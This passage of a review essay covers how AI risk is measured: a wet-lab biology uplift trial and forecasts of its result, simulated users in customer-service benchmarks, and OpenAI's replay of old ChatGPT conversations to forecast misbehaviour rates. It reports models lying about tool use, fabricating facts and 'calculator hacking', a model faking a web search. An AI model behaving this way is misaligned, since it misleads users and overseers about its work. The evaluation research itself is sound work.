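With only nine completions in total, a little luck could have reversed the result. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The ratio of the model group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

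The results don't fit the large effects that many people expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were 27% with models and 12% without. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer completions among 77 novices would have been about one in a million. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% with models and 30% without.

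A doubling is much harder to exclude. If models raised the rate from 5% to 10%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer completions about 11% of the time. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that the models gave no uplift.

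A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem, because so many people in the control group succeeded that a model had little room to make a difference. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three with only the internet, of which a final chemical test confirmed three and two. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck.

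Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task is one that almost nobody can do without AI. Active Site's tasks nearly met that standard, but almost nobody could do them with AI either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded from their pilot that such studies should focus on where and why people go wrong, because they will rarely be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion, and this advice proved sound for the Active Site trial.

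### Better answers at a computer

In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported what looks like the reverse. Their novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, some for as long as 13 hours. Models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (The paper's phrase "4.16 times more accurate" refers to the odds of a right answer. The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

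On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, and experts without models scored 22%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models alone often scored higher than novices with models, so the novices sometimes lowered the score. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%.

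These results come from only 57 people. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the question-based tests, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. The other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience but little biology, did the coding and long design tasks. Some participants had experience of evaluating language models, which most beginners in a laboratory would not have.

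In one of the eight tests, a long virology design problem, people did no better with models, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the key research paper, so there was little left to search for. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also made the comparison less clear. Still, this problem was the closest in subject to the laboratory trial, and its result was similar.

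The two studies can be only partly reconciled by the fact that models supply knowledge while laboratory work also demands manual skill. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of making a correct plan, and the careful handwork that follows succeeds 20% of the time. If models raise the chance of a correct plan to 30%, completions rise from 2% to 6%. Difficult handwork keeps both rates low, but completions should still triple. So the handwork can explain why so few people finished, but not why the two groups finished at similar rates. Similar rates would mean that either the models didn't improve the plans much, or they mostly helped people who would have failed at the bench anyway.

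There is now good evidence that bad plans were a large part of it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the cloning task, which starts with a choice of parts and method that people can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded at the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong parts, and according to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable combination of parts and method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate was 41%.

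This second figure may overstate the novices' skill at the bench, since people who plan well may also work more carefully. But it suggests that much of the failure happened at the computer, where the models should have been most useful, rather than at the bench. Hong and colleagues also noticed that models often proposed the wrong materials for this task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

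The test scores were consistent with this result. A novice who scores 28% on the virology test has outscored the experts but still answered almost three-quarters of the questions wrong. A wrong answer that loses one mark in an exam can set laboratory work back by a week.

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people got more answers right, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people got enough of them right, in order, and then carried out the steps in a laboratory. Models can greatly improve people's answers before laboratory success improves. The two results would conflict only if someone used the test scores to predict the level of laboratory success, which is roughly what the forecasters had to do.

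### Are novices the right people to watch?

The trial's novices may be poor stand-ins even if the laboratory work was realistic, because past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific education, and the FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a US Army biodefence researcher. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a better model would help trained people first, and a trial with novices would detect the danger late.

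In the trial, prior experience in biology made no clear difference to how much models helped with cell culture. But all the participants were near the low end of the range of experience, so the trial can't show whether the same holds for people with more.

The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 250 million adults, of whom 250,000 have advanced training in biology, and one person in a million in either group would release a deadly virus if they could. That country would have, on average, about 250 dangerous novices and 0.25 dangerous biologists. The biologists would be the greater risk only if each were at least 1,000 times as likely to succeed. That condition is easy to meet when novices have essentially no chance, but not once models give them even a small one. The two sides therefore disagree less about who matters than about how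 close novices are to having any chance of success.

One of the trial's senior authors acknowledges in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial directly covered only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work would need closer supervision. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, which makes two randomly chosen groups hard to compare. Testing each expert both with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices, would partly solve this problem.

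The volunteers also differ from a determined group in persistence, money and teamwork. They were quite persistent by ordinary standards, since 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But they had eight weeks, couldn't study the tasks at home, and received an hourly wage plus a bonus. A fraudster gives up when a scheme stops paying, while someone who wants to cause mass death might carry on for years. Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for this: if the imagined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, test at least 100 people with the model, so as to have a reasonable chance of seeing a success that happens 1% of the time. (With exactly 100 people, that chance is 63%.)

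Teamwork might matter even more. The trial blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post on them. If people with the model group's success rates had worked separately in teams of five and shared their successful results, more than a third of teams would have had at least one member succeed at each of the three core tasks, compared with 5% of individuals. For teams without models, the figure would be nearly 30%. A trial of individuals could therefore greatly underestimate how often organised groups would succeed while being roughly right about how little the models added.

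On money, the error probably runs the other way, because the volunteers worked in a fully equipped laboratory with every material in stock, which few lone attackers could afford. RAND (2026) also distinguishes attackers by their resources in its advice on defences. Cutting off materials and information may stop an individual with few resources, but a well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers and may respond only to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

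### From a harmless virus to an outbreak

The virus in the trial cannot reproduce on its own, and Active Site says it is generally simpler to make than influenza. Hong and colleagues also simplified some procedures and let the volunteers do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. For these reasons, the volunteers' success rate is too high an estimate of what they could do with something dangerous.

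Producing a dangerous virus is only one step in a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra lists others, from obtaining materials to turning the agent into a weapon and releasing it. She says it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers rely on tests of single stages.

To relate the trial's results to real-world risk, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When they considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the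 median rose to 0.7%.

So these forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would go with roughly a doubling of the risk. They put a number on the linking assumption, which is rare in this field, but the number is only their opinion. Nobody can check it against a record of AI-assisted outbreaks, and the forecasters had just been badly wrong about the trial itself.

### Newer models, older trial

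Hong and colleagues warn against reading their trial's result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. In the model group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, although models can analyse photographs of failed experiments.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but like the arguments of early 2025, it infers what beginners could do in a laboratory from what models can do at a computer. No laboratory trial with 2026 models, or with trained biologists, seems to have been published yet. Parry's forecasters, more cautious after the first result,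 expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

Better tests could narrow the gap without a new trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the charts and images in existing tests often come from scientific papers and may be tidier than what people see at the bench. The new tasks are closer to laboratory work, but they still test a model alone, without a novice who might misunderstand its advice.

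The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of creating two biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Finding people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

The proposal depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds, months after release, that the model helps too much. A company can do that with a model it hosts, but not with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Guerra's team at RAND found that open-weight models were close to the frontier in capability and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. For those models, a laboratory trial would have to come before release to be of much use.

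## Language models playing the user

Because trials like Active Site's are slow and expensive, many evaluators now use a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to act as the human side of a conversation. Having a model play a person costs a few cents. Most simulated users play people seeking ordinary help, unlike the automated attackers that stand in for criminals, though some evaluators also have models play people in a mental health crisis.

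Unlike a fixed list of prompts, a simulated user can reply when an AI system asks a question, such as a request for a customer's order number. The best evidence on how closely simulated users match people comes from customer service, so it is more relevant to whether AI systems work than to whether they are safe.

### How a simulated customer works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of AI agents, which are models that can act through other software. The agent works for an imaginary shop or airline, has a written policy to follow, and can look up and change records in a database.

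A second model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer and gets an instruction that the agent can't see. In one example, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction adds that the customer is in debt, sad and very brief.

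The two models exchange messages until the simulated customer sends a stop signal. A program then checks whether the database exactly matches the correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. Here the only correct change is the return of the water bottle, and the agent must mention both $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues reworded each instruction until only one final state could be correct, so the program can score a conversation without assessing how it went.

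The original test had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, notes that researchers have since revised the test and added telecom tasks, but that some tasks are still impossible or have no single right answer.

### People on the same tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave the same retail tasks to people and to simulated users, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran each task five times with simulated users, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each.

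To compare the results, the researchers used a *calibration error*:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of zero means that the two success rates match at every level. The figures in this example are invented:

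| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 25% | 10% | 34% | 24 points |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| Easy | 25% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The calibration error is 0.25 × 24 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = 16 points. But the average success rate is 55% in both columns, so someone who compared only the averages would think the simulation was perfect.

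The real data showed a similar pattern. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50% of the time with simulated users, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

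The way the researchers sorted the tasks probably accounts for part of this error. An agent that solves a task one time in five on average has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put that task in the hardest group. Another five runs with the same simulated user would probably have produced some successes in that group too. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of about 14%, and even a perfect simulated user would get a calibration error of nearly 9 points. The sorting can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could make a large difference.

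Results also depend on which model plays the customer. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies testing the same agent could therefore report results about nine points apart if they used different models as the customer.

### Which speakers the simulation fits

The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In the other countries, Seshadri and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

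| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant.

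Every group was compared with the same simulated results, so the differences in calibration error come from the people. The simulated average of 50% almost equals the result for speakers of Standard American English but is about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not learn that its agent served one group worse. The sorting problem affects both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. But race and dialect coincide in this sample, so the study can't show that dialect was the cause.

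Telling the model whom to play did not reliably reduce the calibration error. Giving the simulated user a typical local name and a home city lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed it for Nigerians. Asking the model to be less polite lowered the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks into levels again after each change to the instructions.

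### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2.

Their *User-Sim Index* measures how closely a model resembles the people. It is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

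- Communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- Information, meaning how much the user reveals and how early.
- Clarification, which covers questions, doubts and expressions of certainty.
- Reaction to errors, such as showing frustration, blaming the agent or changing the request.
- Outcomes, which is 100 minus the calibration error in points.
- Ratings, which compares the model's survey answers about the agent with people's answers.

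Each of the first four scores compares how often or how strongly a feature appears in the model's messages and in people's. If the value is M for the model and H for people, the score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

The "people" column below shows how closely separate groups of participants matched one another, which is a realistic ceiling for a model.

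| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest, but it predicted the agent's success as well as another group of people did. GPT-5.1 had a high index, 73.5, but predicted less accurately, with a calibration error of 17.2 points. A model can apparently predict how often an agent succeeds without sounding much like a customer, so the index is a poor guide to whether a simulated success rate is accurate.

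Most of the simulated customers were too easy to deal with. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three messages, compared with the person's eight.

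The models also seldom pushed back. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, one person bluntly repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add bags to a reservation that didn't match the trip. Overall, people used more accusatory language, while GPT-4o more often changed its request (in 19.1% of messages, against 8.4% for people). These figures come from matching words in all messages, including those that didn't follow an error, so they are only a rough measure of how users react to mistakes.

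The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people as users and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents.

Success here means passing the database check, but participants often disagreed with its result. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed a wrong entry in the database, so their judgement isn't necessarily better. Still, the check apparently isn't a very good proxy for customer satisfaction.

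### Why a stronger model can be a worse customer

Developers train chatbots to be clear, patient and helpful, but real customers are often none of these, so more of this training can make a model less realistic as a customer even as it improves as an assistant. OpenAI's GPT series was the only one Zhou and colleagues tested in which models with a higher place in a public chatbot ranking reliably had a higher User-Sim Index. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7.

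Four small models trained for role-play or human-like conversation scored at most 67.2, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models couldn't follow the complicated instructions. A simulated customer has to be capable enough to remember what it wants, but more ability beyond that doesn't necessarily make it more realistic.

Asking the model to act more realistically didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index also fell, from 70.9 to 64.6.

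Newer models may no longer be too agreeable when they play the user. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real conversations where the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements, about twice as often as the real users.

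Luna's objections depended much more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right. Luna pushed back 16% of the time when the chatbot endorsed a correct view and 58% of the time when it endorsed a wrong one, while real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then restated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

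This matters for tests of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A good test needs users who insist on something false after the chatbot has told them the truth. A simulated user that argues mainly when the chatbot is mistaken seldom does this. Huang used language models to judge both pushback and correctness, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between Luna and the real users is large.

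### Paid customers and paying customers

The people in both τ-bench studies were proxies too. Researchers paid them to play customers, so they had no money or travel plans at stake and had to learn what they wanted from written instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some participants may have overlooked part of their instructions. Real customers know what they want, so they would probably make this kind of mistake less often.

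*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers' messages with real ones, drawing on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. For a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a model the text up to a certain point and had it write the parent's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages.

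The simulation was fairly accurate for parents who later paid. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. In 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones, the parent seemed to be weighing up a purchase. One real parent wrote only "Busy", where the simulated parent asked about the price. After a sales pitch, simulated parents were weighing up a purchase 75% of the time and real ones 45%, so a developer relying on the simulation would overestimate how well pitching works.

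Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient nearly removed the average bias, but it made the simulated buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that the model still couldn't predict who would leave. That standard may be too strict, because the model has only the conversation so far, and a parent may have already decided to leave without saying so. Even a perfect simulation based on the conversation alone would make non-buyers look somewhat too keen and buyers somewhat too reluctant.

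### Hostile and distressed users

None of these studies tested hostile users, and no study published in 2026 appears to have compared simulated hostile or distressed users with real ones. The closest is *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), in which paid participants shopped for clothes with either a good assistant or a deliberately unhelpful one. Participants reported more than twice as much frustration with the unhelpful one. Models playing the shopper adapted to the unhelpful assistant more realistically when they had been trained on real conversations or given examples to copy than when they had only written instructions, but all of them still differed noticeably from people.

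*Lost in Delusion* (2026) has a model play 30 invented people, some of them with delusions, in 16-turn conversations, and uses human raters to check a sample of the automated safety scores. The human ratings help establish whether the scores are right, but not whether real people in distress would write such messages. Clinicians can rate how realistic simulated conversations are, but *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in mental health, warns against drawing conclusions from such ratings, because clinicians may be most familiar with therapy transcripts and people tend to be more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates vulnerable users with a psychological model, leaves comparison with real conversations to future work.

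*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. It does not compare the results with those from live or simulated users, because such an experiment was too difficult to design. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and the share rose to 41.1% if the model also saw 350 earlier messages. A short simulated conversation could miss that increase.

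We therefore don't know whether simulated distress makes chatbots look safer or more dangerous than they are. If models describe a crisis as fully and politely as they describe a faulty air purifier, a chatbot will recognise it more easily than many real crises. But a model might instead exaggerate the symptoms and provoke failures that few real users would meet.

### The case for simulation

Simulation lets evaluators test many more situations than they could with people. In 2024, a τ-bench retail task cost about 61 cents, including 23 cents for the simulated customer.

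Simulated users can also repeat a request without remembering earlier attempts. Yao and colleagues used this to show that GPT-4o, which solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, had less than a 25% chance of solving the same task on all eight of eight attempts. A person who repeated a task eight times would learn from the earlier attempts, and differences between eight people would not be due to chance alone.

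In tests about suicide or psychosis, simulation also protects people, because nobody in a crisis has to talk to an untested chatbot and no tester has to spend days pretending to be suicidal.

Tests with simulated users might still rank agents correctly even if the success rates they produce are wrong. Neither τ-bench study can show whether they do, because each tested only one agent with people. The ranking could change if one agent is better than another at handling short, incomplete or irritated messages, since simulated customers send too few of them to reveal the difference. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. The human results could also help correct the simulated success rates.

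## Past conversations standing in for future ones

An AI company can test a new model on messages that people sent to its last one, rather than on simulated messages that only approximate what people would type. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with newer models, forecast how often each model would misbehave in use, and compared the forecasts with the actual rates.

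Old conversations are still a proxy for future ones, but using them requires an unusually weak assumption, that people will talk to the new model much as they talked to the old one. The company can check this within weeks of a release.

### How a replay works

To forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, Williams and colleagues have it continue past ChatGPT conversations. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form and then asked a follow-up question, the researchers keep the conversation through the follow-up, delete everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 reply. They pick user messages at random from past traffic, so common requests come up often and strange ones rarely, as in real use.

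An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list. The final list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. Once the list is final, another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each reply with fixed instructions, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, it grades a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies in the same way, and the share it flags is the actual rate.

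In the paper's notation, X → Y means model X replies to conversations people had with model Y. The rate of some misbehaviour in those replies, r(X → Y), is used to forecast r(X), the rate once X itself is in use. Because the same grader produces both rates, a match shows only that the replay predicted the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses half of all lies, both rates will be too low and can still agree.

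The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the team made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. The team registered one set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and another on 20 April, after improving the replay software. By then the model had been in use for more than a month, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team therefore couldn't have fitted its forecasts to the results, but the improved set came too late to help a company decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

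### Up or down

The main alternative to the replay was a set OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. With either method, the team predicted a rise or fall by comparing the new model's result with the old model's.

Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%), which is close to chance. Across all tracked categories, including those without challenging prompts, the replay was right for 84% of changes this large.

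Extremism accounts for much of the gap. None of the four models failed on any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change three times in a row. The actual rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6, so the team counted three misses. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Neither method did well on smaller changes, where the replay was right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine.

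Challenging prompts are also a poor guide to how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5 failed on 24% of the harassment prompts, but the grader found harassment in only 0.03% of its real replies. To convert prompt failure rates into real ones, Williams and colleagues fitted a line on a logarithmic scale for each category, using results from three earlier models, which is very few data points for this. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2, so the line predicted that the real rate would fall to 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate barely changed, ending at 11.4 per 100,000, close to the replay's forecast of 12.0. A model can improve a great deal on the conversations that earlier models failed on without improving much on the rest.

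The replay estimated the rate better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't call this a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the rival estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts they had registered before the release, the replay's advantage wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

### The forecast of no change

One way to forecast without replaying past conversations is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This forecast was hard to beat. The figures below are cases per 100,000 replies.

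| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its worst failure was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's actual rate, but the rate tripled.

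The replay was more accurate than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rate changed less. This makes sense if the replay has some bias of its own, because a forecast of no change is nearly right whenever the rate changes little.

The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If a behaviour occurs K times in N replies, a forecast rate of p gets the penalty

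−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and the method with the lower average penalty wins. The replay's average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast, so the test gave no support to the claim that replaying is better (p = 0.66).

This penalty gives most weight to common behaviours, so the replay was penalised more for its 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts than for its 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The replay would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools, where it succeeded, had been excluded. Because so few categories decided the result, the test is weak evidence for or against the replay.

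Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates from three releases, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some misbehaviours are about a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

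### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because people's conversations have changed or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed its own conversations with it. In that replay the model and the conversations are both the real ones, so any remaining gap must come from the replay environment, such as different software or a web search that returns different pages. The full error is then a product of two parts:

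r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket is the effect of using old conversations, and the second is the effect of the environment. If old conversations double a forecast and the environment halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in that error. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened because they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

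The conversations apparently changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which supports the linking assumption. However, for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. The team now thinks it should have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of several weeks' worth.

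Reproducing the environment is harder when a model works through tools. A coding task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools by writing what each command would have returned. They then showed a judge model the real and replayed endings of the same task. At first, the judge mistook the replay for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model had the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network, the figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

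### Whether the model can tell

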